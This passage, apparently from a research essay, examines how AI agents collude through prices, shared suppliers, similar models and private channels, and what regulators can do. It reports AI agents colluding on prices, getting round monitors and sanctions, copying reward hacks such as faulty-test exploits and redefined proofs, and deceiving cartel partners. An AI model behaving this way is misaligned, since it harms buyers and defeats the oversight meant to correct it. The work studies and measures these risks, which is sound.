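In Myerson's model, agents in different components of the communication graph gain nothing extra by acting jointly. But some agents can coordinate without messages, and a regulator that relied on the graph would miss it. They can respond to public signals such as prices, depend on the same supplier, or run on models so similar that they reach the same conclusions. Agents may also improvise a channel. Clark reported in *Import AI 472* that in 2026 researchers found AI agents coordinating through a public website that nobody had provided for that purpose.

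### Colluding through prices

Tacit collusion can begin when one seller raises its price and another follows, with the threat of retaliation holding both prices up. *Position* (2026), a paper presented at ICML, notes that tacit collusion is largely legal in the world's major economies, although it can harm buyers as much as an explicit deal. It is legal partly because people find it hard to do. Many prices lie above the competitive level, and sellers that cannot talk have no easy way to settle on one.

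In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing algorithms could collude without communicating. Their agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price in each situation, tries prices partly at random, and updates the table with the results. Pairs of these agents learned to charge more than the competitive price without any instruction to collude, and the threat of retaliation kept prices high. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that the result also held with unequal costs, fluctuating demand and more firms. But the agents began by pricing at random, and training ended only when their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, so few firms would let an agent train for that long on real customers.

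*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) shows how such strategies work in a smaller version of the same market. Two firms each choose among three prices and react only to the previous round's pair of prices, so there are nine possible situations. In the paper's examples of collusion, when one firm undercuts the other, both charge the competitive price for one round and then return to the high price. Across all levels of patience, the game has 101 equilibria, and 73 of them lead mainly to prices above the competitive level. Of the other 28, 27 contain a permanent punishment, so firms that started at a high price would stay there.

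Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 agents a way to keep notes between rounds and told them only to maximise profit. The agents charged more than the competitive price. Rewording the instructions changed how far prices rose, but they stayed above the competitive level. Weaker models had difficulty colluding at all.

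*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) notes that how often language models cooperate in experimental games varies substantially with the model and the framing of the prompt. A regulator therefore could not infer how one provider's model would behave from how another's does.

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence is still the rise in margins at German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the stations' algorithms had no explicit communication channel. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted an algorithm. Tacit collusion explains that pattern better than the simpler possibility that each algorithm was just good at pricing.

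*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how agents would react to undercutting, so high prices alone do not prove it. If one of two agents cuts its price and the other does nothing, the first has an incentive to keep the lower price, and no cartel exists. Earlier studies of language models mostly inferred punishment from correlations between one firm's price and its rival's previous price, or from what the agents wrote. A more direct test is to force one agent to undercut and watch how the other responds. Whether high prices are enforced makes no difference to buyers while those prices last, but it matters to a regulator deciding what to do. A single aggressive competitor could end high prices that nobody enforces, whereas a cartel would punish that competitor.

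### How fragile is tacit collusion?

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion persists when sellers differ. Their agents ran on the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices, but not the formula that determined demand. It then chose a price and wrote a plan for later rounds. Each unit cost the seller 1. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was 1.92. A run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

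The researchers set each agent's patience through its prompt. Patient agents used a discount factor of 0.95, while short-sighted agents considered only the current round. Each row below averages ten runs.

| Agents | Rounds to settle | Average price | Lift above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 159 | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
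| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | never | 1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | never | 1.51 | 3% |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the final round.

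Unequal patience more than halved the lift, and unequal data reduced it by about two thirds. The effect of unequal patience was weaker than in the standard theory, where a single short-sighted seller ends collusion completely because no future loss can deter it. In one typical run, the patient agent held its price at 1.65 to avoid a price war, while the other charged about 1.60.

For unequal data, Keppo and colleagues add the chance of escaping detection to the usual repeated-game condition. Let ρ be the probability that a seller notices when its rival undercuts. If colluding earns 1 per round, undercutting earns 2 and competing earns 0, the rival goes along with the collusion only if

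$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

The threshold is 0.50 when a seller notices every price cut, 0.67 when it notices half of them, and 1 when it notices none, so in that last case no amount of patience is enough. In the experiment, the agent without its rival's price history mostly kept its price at 1.60. The better-informed agent noticed this and settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers.

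A difference in model size barely changed the final price but more than doubled the time agents took to reach it. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. Unequal agents can therefore settle more easily into the roles of leader and follower, which would otherwise require some agreement.

The figures for three, four and five agents make collusion look weaker than it was, because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition is stronger with more sellers, so the right benchmark is lower. In this market, the competitive price p for N identical sellers satisfies

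$$p=1+\frac{0.25}{1-s},\qquad s=\frac{e^{(2-p)/0.25}}{N\,e^{(2-p)/0.25}+1},$$

where s is each seller's share of potential customers. This gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the lifts are 46%, 23% and 15%. Three agents charged 2.00 on average, which is also what a monopolist selling all three products would charge. Adding sellers did weaken collusion from the fourth one on, but even the five agents that never settled on a common price were still charging well above the competitive level.

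A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs of each set-up, gave even less encouraging results. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, and the gap fell only to 36% when the agents had unequal patience and to 42% when they had unequal data. All three average prices are above the 1.92 that a profit-maximising monopolist would charge. Differences between agents do lower prices, as Keppo and colleagues say, but buyers could not rely on them for protection.

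### Dividing a market, and policing it

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had two firms choose how much of two goods to produce in each round, with the price of each good falling as total output rose. If each firm concentrates on a different good, both come close to a monopoly. The agents could not message each other, but they saw the past 30 rounds of quantities, prices, profits and market shares, and each kept private notes.

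The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much each firm specialised, and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the competitive equilibrium. A score of 4 means severe collusion. They compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each:

- No rules: the agents simply maximised profit.
- Written rules: each agent's prompt also included a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division.
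- Enforced sanctions: a program watched the public market data and penalised firms that showed signs of collusion.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Without communicating, the agents reached severe collusion in half of the runs with no rules. A written ban on collusion had only a small, unreliable effect on average. Under the ban, Grok-4 Fast's mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

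The program looked for firms changing output in step, quantities that stayed suspiciously similar, one firm dominating a good, and firms specialising. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It suspended firms from the market in the most persistent cases. A firm could return to good standing if the signs of collusion faded. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs passed without any action.

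Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from colluding, p the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, and S the expected loss if it does. Deterrence is sufficient if

$$pS\ \ge\ \Delta\pi.$$

If collusion adds 100 per round and a sanction follows a quarter of the time, the expected loss from a sanction has to be at least 400. This condition doesn't involve a communication graph, so a regulator that can fine firms could apply the condition without knowing how the agents were coordinating.

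These results call for caution because the program penalised largely the same features that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents could have learned to stay under the thresholds while keeping some of the benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that drop came from the fines. The experiment also had only two firms.

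The evidence on whether written instructions prevent collusion is inconsistent. *Position* found that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when their prompts told them not to. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it, barely above cost. In the market-division experiment, however, the written rules made GPT-5-mini collude more. The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a successful test in one market is weak evidence about another.

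The same is true of human-style supervision. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez ran a repeated pricing game between two sellers and tested three kinds of oversight: recording the agents' decisions, making an agent revise its price once, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Revision worked best for DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed its price below the competitive benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three kinds of oversight.

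The agents' notes help explain the differences. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the regulator's cap as a target to overshoot, GPT-5.4 mini settled just under it, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the lower price as something it had discovered about the market. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes with their public justifications and with a form on which they could disclose their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably showed how an agent understood the rule. A regulator would do better to monitor prices than explanations, and would need to test each model separately.

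### A shared supplier is a hub

If all twelve firms get their prices from the same pricing service, the graph is a star with the service at its hub and 12 links. A regulator that looked only for links between the firms' agents would find none of the 66 possible links, yet all twelve firms would be in the same component. The service can carry information between them, or recommend prices that benefit them as a group without telling any of them why.

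The service can also take a large share of the gain. Suppose that any s of the 12 firms can make 6(s − 1) by colluding, as in the earlier example, but that they can collude only through the service, which cannot rig anything itself. If k firms are already present when the service joins, it adds 6(k − 1), or nothing if k is zero. Its Myerson value is the average of these amounts over every k from 0 to 12, which is about 30.5 out of a total of 66. Each firm gets just under 3.

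The most prominent attempt to cut links of this kind is the US case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The first complaint dates to August 2024, according to the Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. The government alleged that the software set rents using nonpublic information that competing landlords had shared, that some of its features limited price cuts and aligned competitors' prices, and that landlords had exchanged sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite separate research by Calder-Wang and Kim that links shared rental-pricing software to higher rents during economic recoveries.

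The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* describes the settlement that the two sides proposed in November 2025. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned prices, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

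A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The federal claims against RealPage therefore ended without a trial or a ruling on whether it had broken the law. The states that had sued alongside the federal government did not join the settlement, and in June 2026 the California Attorney General's Office described their litigation against RealPage and three landlords as ongoing. A separate class action by renters against RealPage and about 50 property owners and operators ended in settlements worth nearly $360 million. A court approved them that autumn, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

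In graph terms, the federal settlement keeps the hub but restricts what can pass through it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, one of the three landlords, takes the same approach. Filed that July, it bars the company from using software that draws on rivals' nonpublic data or pools data from different owners' buildings. It also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with other landlords to use a particular product. The company may still use RealPage software that complies with RealPage's own settlement, and public asking rents remain available to everyone.

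A settlement between several states and Greystar, another large landlord, went further. Greystar agreed to pay $7 million and stop using RealPage's software or similar products for pricing, according to the news site Common Dreams. That removes Greystar from the star altogether. The site also quotes antitrust lawyer Basel Musharbash as saying that the federal deal "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy."

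Whether the federal approach works depends on what landlords can learn without the hub. Keppo and colleagues present their unequal-data result as support for the approach, but their experiment only loosely matches the rental market. Only one of the two sellers in the experiment lost information, and it could no longer see any of its rival's past prices. RealPage's customers all lose the same information and can still see asking rents. Their situation resembles that of the pair of equally informed agents, whose prices rose by 22%.

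The settlement helps mainly by hiding the rents actually signed, including private discounts, which makes it harder to catch a landlord that offers a tenant an unadvertised free month. In the condition above, this lowers ρ and raises the patience that collusion requires. The protection is modest if landlords are patient. It would also be weaker without the statewide limit on models, because year-old data that identified local rivals could still expose a landlord that had quietly undercut them.

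### Similar models that reason alike

Even using only public data, many landlords could run the same software on the same information. The same would be true of twelve firms whose agents all ran on one provider's model. *Position* asks whether their decisions would still be independent, an assumption competition law relies on.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) explains how agents' decisions could become linked. If two bidding agents apply the same function to the same public data, their bids move together even though neither knows anything about the other. Suppose, for example, that two independent agents each bid aggressively in a random half of all auctions. They compete hard against each other in a quarter of the auctions. If a shared rule makes one agent aggressive exactly when the other is not, they never compete hard against each other. Each agent still bids aggressively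 half the time, so an auditor who examined either one alone would see no change. The paper also notes that the model's supplier might collect the gain while the firms bid in good faith.

It therefore recommends measuring how many independent decision-makers a market contains. In the four-firm market discussed earlier, if the firms' agents ran on two models and all the agents on each model acted as one, the markup over cost would rise from 12 to 20, as it does with two cartels. With a single model, it would rise to 30. This is the extreme case, since agents with different instructions and data would rarely act as one, but it involves no links between agents.

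The evidence that requiring firms to use different providers would prevent collusion is weak. In the market-division experiment with no rules, pairs of agents on the same model averaged a score of 2.98, while pairs on models from different providers averaged 3.22. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no evidence that mixing providers reliably disrupts collusion. Differences in size did not help in Keppo and colleagues' experiments either.

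A more fundamental difference between algorithms may do more to prevent collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, the two never settled on a common price, although the lowest price still ended 2% or 8% above the competitive level, depending on whether the Q-learning agent kept learning. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that even two Q-learning agents return to competitive pricing if each has trained with a different partner, because their strategies fit only the rival they trained against. Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same writing about business and competition, which plausibly explains why they can collude without having trained together.

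A single seller with a simpler approach could sometimes be enough to bring prices down. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study a market in which the cheapest seller wins every sale, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The AI agents play an equilibrium that may keep the price at 1. One seller then switches to a "no-regret" strategy, meaning one that does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have done. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price can be at most

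$$\frac{\ln N+1}{N}.$$

With twelve sellers, the limit is 0.29, and it drops to 0.09 if any five of them switch. Collina and colleagues consider people who set prices by hand, but a firm could also program an agent to behave this way. The regulator could then lower prices by persuading a few firms to change how they price, without changing any links. If the remaining agents can tell who has switched and adapt to it, the guarantee fails and prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

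## Experiments that change who AI agents can talk to

A regulator that can only remove links needs to know how agents' behaviour changes when a link is removed. Several experiments with language models are relevant because researchers switched a channel on or off or changed the shape of the graph. The experiments measure three outcomes: agents may plan together against outsiders, copy a neighbour's bad conduct without agreeing to anything, or pass on a false claim while trying to do their own task well. Removing a link can reduce one of these but leave another unchanged or make it worse.

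### A private channel inside a cooperative team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied teams of agents that are all supposed to pursue one shared goal. In three separate tasks, the agents divide up software tickets, schedule meetings, and manage patients and supplies across hospital departments. They exchange messages before each agent commits to its choices. A formula scores every possible set of choices, so the researchers can calculate how much the team loses when some members work together against the goal.

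Let F(x) be the team's total reward from a set of choices x. Let x* be the choices the team makes when it works as intended, and x̃ the choices it makes when a coalition coordinates on something else. The coalition is Δ-collusive, for some Δ above zero, if

$$F(x^{*})-F(\tilde{x})\ \ge\ \Delta.$$

Unlike the definition from Foxabbott and colleagues, this one doesn't require the colluders to gain anything. A second measure, the coalition's advantage, covers who gains. It is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members, where an agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. For example, if the others each missed out on 7 and the members each missed out on 2, the advantage would be 5. Neither measure can distinguish collusion from poor planning in a single run, so both require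 comparing matched runs with and without the private channel. The researchers also had a language model rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Its ratings matched the consensus of human raters about as closely as a single human's did.

In the main test, two randomly chosen agents had a private channel as well as the team's public one, and their instructions did not suggest colluding. Across 19 models, with ten matched runs each, the private channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what would be expected by chance.

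The channel therefore changed what agents said more reliably than what they did. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then often choose non-collusive actions. Even the change in talk was modest. Only two models' ratings rose by a full point or more, and a rating of 1 means very weak hints. In the paper's example of a private message from an agent with no instruction to collude, the agent claims a task and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would.

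Ten runs per model may be too few to detect an effect on actions. In 50 matched runs of GPT-4.1-mini, the channel raised the pair's advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers chose that model because its effect had looked large in the first test, so the result is only suggestive.

Agents instructed to maximise the pair's joint reward colluded more. The pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the rating rose by at least a point in 15. Even then, some agents failed to carry out their plans. In one set of runs with six Kimi K2 agents, the two colluders gained little even when they could choose before everyone else, and they didn't take better options that were available.

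The harm also depends on what the colluders control. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to damage the team even at their own expense. Those that included the agent in charge of shared supplies raised the team's loss to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions of departments alone, with the same kind of private channel, caused losses of 0.07 to 0.20.

### Collusion on graphs of different shapes

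Nakamura and colleagues also added the private channel to teams with different communication graphs. Teams on the complete graph performed better and were less prone to collude unprompted. This may be because the pair could already talk on a complete graph, so the channel added only secrecy, while on a sparser graph it could also supply a missing link. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

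In another test, a coalition tried to secure the best software tickets for itself. The table shows its members' average regret on three kinds of graph. Higher regret means the coalition colluded less successfully. On the random graph, chance determines which agents are linked.

| Model | Star | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
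| Kimi K2 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

The colluders did worst on the star network with all three models. But the other agents may also find it harder to coordinate when everything goes through a hub, so this doesn't mean that a star protects them. Each figure is the average of only five runs, and GPT-4o-mini's results on the star ranged from 0 to 20.2.

The pattern changed when the colluders tried to persuade the others. No graph shape was reliably bad for colluders. When they claimed authority over who did what, GPT-4o-mini's average regret fell from 8.2 to 3.1 on the star but rose from 3.6 to 9.4 on the random graph. The researchers attribute such increases to colluders choosing the same task and getting in each other's way.

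Monitoring had a clearer effect. The researchers left the private channel open but had a language model read it and report any private deals over tasks on the public board. In 40 matched runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, the coalition's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Letting rival sellers talk

The twelve firms' agents are rivals, so market experiments are a closer comparison than team experiments. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran an auction with five buyers and five sellers, all using GPT-4.1. Each unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, and the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. Every agent could trade one unit in each of 30 rounds. Each seller could message all the other sellers once per round in ten sessions, while sellers couldn't message each other in another ten.

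When the sellers could message each other, their private reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate, and their asking prices stayed above 90 and moved closer together over time. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. The table also includes three variants in which the sellers could talk.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
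|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Talking raised the average price but not the sellers' profits. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers apparently asked for so much that many buyers wouldn't trade. This isn't collusion under the definition from Foxabbott and colleagues, because the sellers didn't gain, but the buyers were still worse off because they paid more and bought less. The confidence intervals for price and profit overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the change in asking prices and planning.

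The overseer was another AI agent that read the sellers' messages. If it found strong evidence of collusion, the sellers could send at most five characters at a time from then on. With the overseer in place, the average price was slightly lower than in the sessions without messages. But the overseer made almost no difference when the sellers' prompt included a message from the CEO threatening to decommission agents with poor margins.

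*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a smaller auction in which only part of the graph was removed in some games. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send messages. They were instructed to maximise profit, with no mention of coordination. Another language model rated the games for illegal conduct. Across 13 models, the share of games rated at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Agents could send messages in all these games, so the figures don't show how much the channel contributed.

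In other games, agents couldn't message others on their own side of the market. Some sellers then made deals with buyers. In one game, Claude Opus 4 and a buyer agreed on an asking price of 40 and a bid of 64 so that they would trade with each other at the midpoint of 52. They repeatedly confirmed the deal over several rounds. Such a deal helps the pair at the expense of rival buyers and sellers.

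Myerson's model helps explain why this restriction was weak. The restriction removed six of the 15 possible links, but the nine links between buyers and sellers still joined all six agents in one component, so a buyer could have passed messages between two sellers. The examples show that agents can find such deals, but not how often they do.

Agents can also use a channel to deceive their partners. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, language models run vending-machine businesses. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Sol proposed that none of them sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according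 to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Claude Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Earlier models had formed similar cartels. Claude Opus 4.6 organised one with rivals including GPT-5.2, according to Inc., and Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes other business simulations, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. The proportion of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference in cartels.

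The agents in these simulations had a communication channel, so the results don't show what they would charge without one. In the pricing experiments in the previous section, language models were able to raise prices without exchanging any messages.

### Agents that can refuse a link

Two agents can collude through a private channel only if both agree to use it. Zeng and Rudzicz, whose card game showed how much two players could gain from a secret channel, also tested how readily agents accept one. In the basic version, the offer describes the channel as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepts picks a partner, and the channel opens only if the partner accepts too.

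Ten of the twelve models accepted every such offer, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one. Their refusals also blocked channels that other agents wanted. GPT-4.1 always accepted but usually picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, so the channel opened only 30% of the time, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-R1. An agent that could approach a second partner after a refusal would presumably open a channel more often.

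The refusals also depended on wording. When the offer described the same channel neutrally, without mentioning that it was unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer. Real messaging tools rarely come with a warning that they are unfair, which limits how far a regulator can rely on agents to decline a harmful link.

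Zeng and Rudzicz also offered a tool that gives both partners the same secret hint, for example to avoid challenging each other in the card game. The partners exchange no messages through it. Pairs with either tool coordinated against the other players. Like the shared pricing service, the hint would still be available if messages between players were banned.

### Copying a neighbour's cheating

Bad conduct can also spread without any joint plan. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written specifically to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

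For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Some were 16-by-16 triangular grids whose edges wrapped around, so each agent had six neighbours, many of them linked to each other. In the rest, Vaid reshuffled the links so that an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to each other. Both designs had 768 links. Each network contained one agent that always cheated, 64 that always submitted honest code, and 191 that ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna and made their own decisions. Over five rounds, each agent could see its neighbours' code from the previous round, but no label showed whether the system had accepted it.

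Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

The planted cheater can't explain all of the cheating. In that first round, only its six neighbours had seen its code, at most 3% of the 191 agents, yet 11% cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did after seeing an empty record. The comparison between 44% and 2% also isn't randomised, because the agents' earlier behaviour helped determine who later had cheating neighbours.

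Vaid's smaller experiments provide stronger evidence that agents copy cheating, because they changed only what an agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheating and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

The shape of the network may have mattered too. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the reshuffled networks and 26% on the grid, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of this size. More spread in the reshuffled networks would make sense, because up to 186 other agents can be within three links of the planted cheater there, compared with 36 on the grid. The choice of problem made a larger difference. On the second problem, no agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions.

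Links also carry warnings, so cutting them to contain a cheat would block messages that help to stop it. When the honest agents in the networks warned others about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In another experiment, each agent saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning 12 did, and with two warnings only 2. A warning did much less once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the shared record: 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

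A shared store of work can spread cheating faster than links between neighbours, because everyone can read it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that wrote mathematical proofs for an automated checker. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

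Outside a controlled experiment, it is hard to tell whether agents learned to cheat from others or were already inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about the OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board. Those agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so closing it earlier might have prevented less cheating than one would expect from the number of agents that used it.

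### False claims and cross-checking

Nakamura and colleagues used their meeting-scheduling task to study how lies spread. Some agents falsely claimed, for example, that a colleague was away on a trip and unavailable all week. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and communicated over complete graphs, paths, stars and three kinds of random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs link pairs of agents at random. Barabási–Albert graphs have a few hubs with many links. Watts–Strogatz graphs mostly link nearby agents but include some long-distance shortcuts.

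When each liar targeted a different colleague, belief in the false claims often stayed low on the complete graph and the star. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the short distances on these graphs, where no two agents are more than two links apart. Honest agents can therefore check a claim with others nearby and reject it if the answers conflict. The number of links can't be the explanation, because a star has as many links as a path with the same number of agents.

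Cross-checking worked less well when all the liars repeated the same claim about one colleague. On most of the graphs, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. The team's total reward did not fall proportionately, since the claim affected only that colleague's meetings. Lies about many different colleagues convinced fewer agents but did more damage to the overall schedule.

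Together with the results on copying, this suggests that the regulator faces a trade-off, because long distances between agents may slow both the spread of bad conduct and its correction. If messages travel one link per round, both cheating and a warning about it could take 11 rounds to cross a path of twelve agents, compared with two rounds on a star. But agents on a star have no second route for checking a claim if the hub lies.

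The trade-off is still an inference from experiments that used different tasks and models. None of them compared copying and correction on the same range of graphs.

Agents can check facts without relying on each other. When Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a reliable record of the targeted colleague's availability, acceptance of the false claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none. The liars sent about as many messages as before. A regulator that limited links between agents could use such records to replace some of the cross-checking that those limits prevented.

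### Fixed partners and cooperation

If agents keep the same partners, the threat of punishment should help sustain cooperation. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Groups of 8 or 25 agents, arranged in a ring with two, four or six neighbours each, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent either helped all its neighbours, giving up 10 points for each, or helped none of them. In comparison games, the agents met random partners instead.

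Han and colleagues based the design on an earlier experiment in which people established cooperation on a fixed network when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours. The models behaved differently. GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed ones, and GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in all the larger networks. GPT-4 often cooperated when it had only two neighbours, especially if the benefits were large, but its cooperation fell sharply as the number of neighbours grew.

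If current models behave in the same way, a colluding ring with fixed partners may be less stable than the theory predicts. Agents that try to ration a shared pool would have the same difficulty. But Han and colleagues used 2024 models, told them to imitate human players, and repeated each set-up only five times. The agents also sent no messages. The links between them determined whose choices affected whom, and a regulator who restricted communication wouldn't change that.

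### The missing experiment

In Myerson's model, removing a link reduces the total that colluders can gain only if the removal splits a component. None of these experiments tests that prediction directly. Agrawal and colleagues compared five connected sellers with five isolated ones, the most extreme split possible, and tried nothing in between. Zeng and Rudzicz added a channel between just two of four players. Vaid's grids are connected, and the reshuffled networks almost certainly are too. Nakamura and colleagues used random graphs, which can be disconnected by chance, but they didn't compare connected graphs with disconnected ones.

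A direct test would keep the number of links the same and change only whether they connect everyone. Twelve selling agents could have 11 links in a star in some runs and 11 links within two separate groups of six in others. Myerson's model predicts that the split would cut the total gain from 66 to 60 in the earlier bid-rigging scheme where small groups can collude, and from 66 to 0 in the one that needs at least seven agents. A third set of runs with no links would show how much the agents can achieve without messages.

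Such a test would also have to measure buyers' losses separately from sellers' profits, because the sellers in the double auction harmed buyers without increasing their own profits. A test of the worked model of overgrowth would have to let agents choose how much of a harmful activity to do, such as how many automated calls to make. Some runs should let agents look for new channels after existing ones are cut, as real agents have done. Otherwise, splitting the graph could appear to work only because the experiment prevented the agents from reconnecting it.

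## Harm that does not come from collusion

Even a split that stopped all collusion would not prevent other kinds of harm, and it could make some of them worse. Agents can overload a service, use up a shared reserve or break into a computer without agreeing on anything. Each harm has its own cause, so the regulator needs different remedies.

### Too many agents for the capacity

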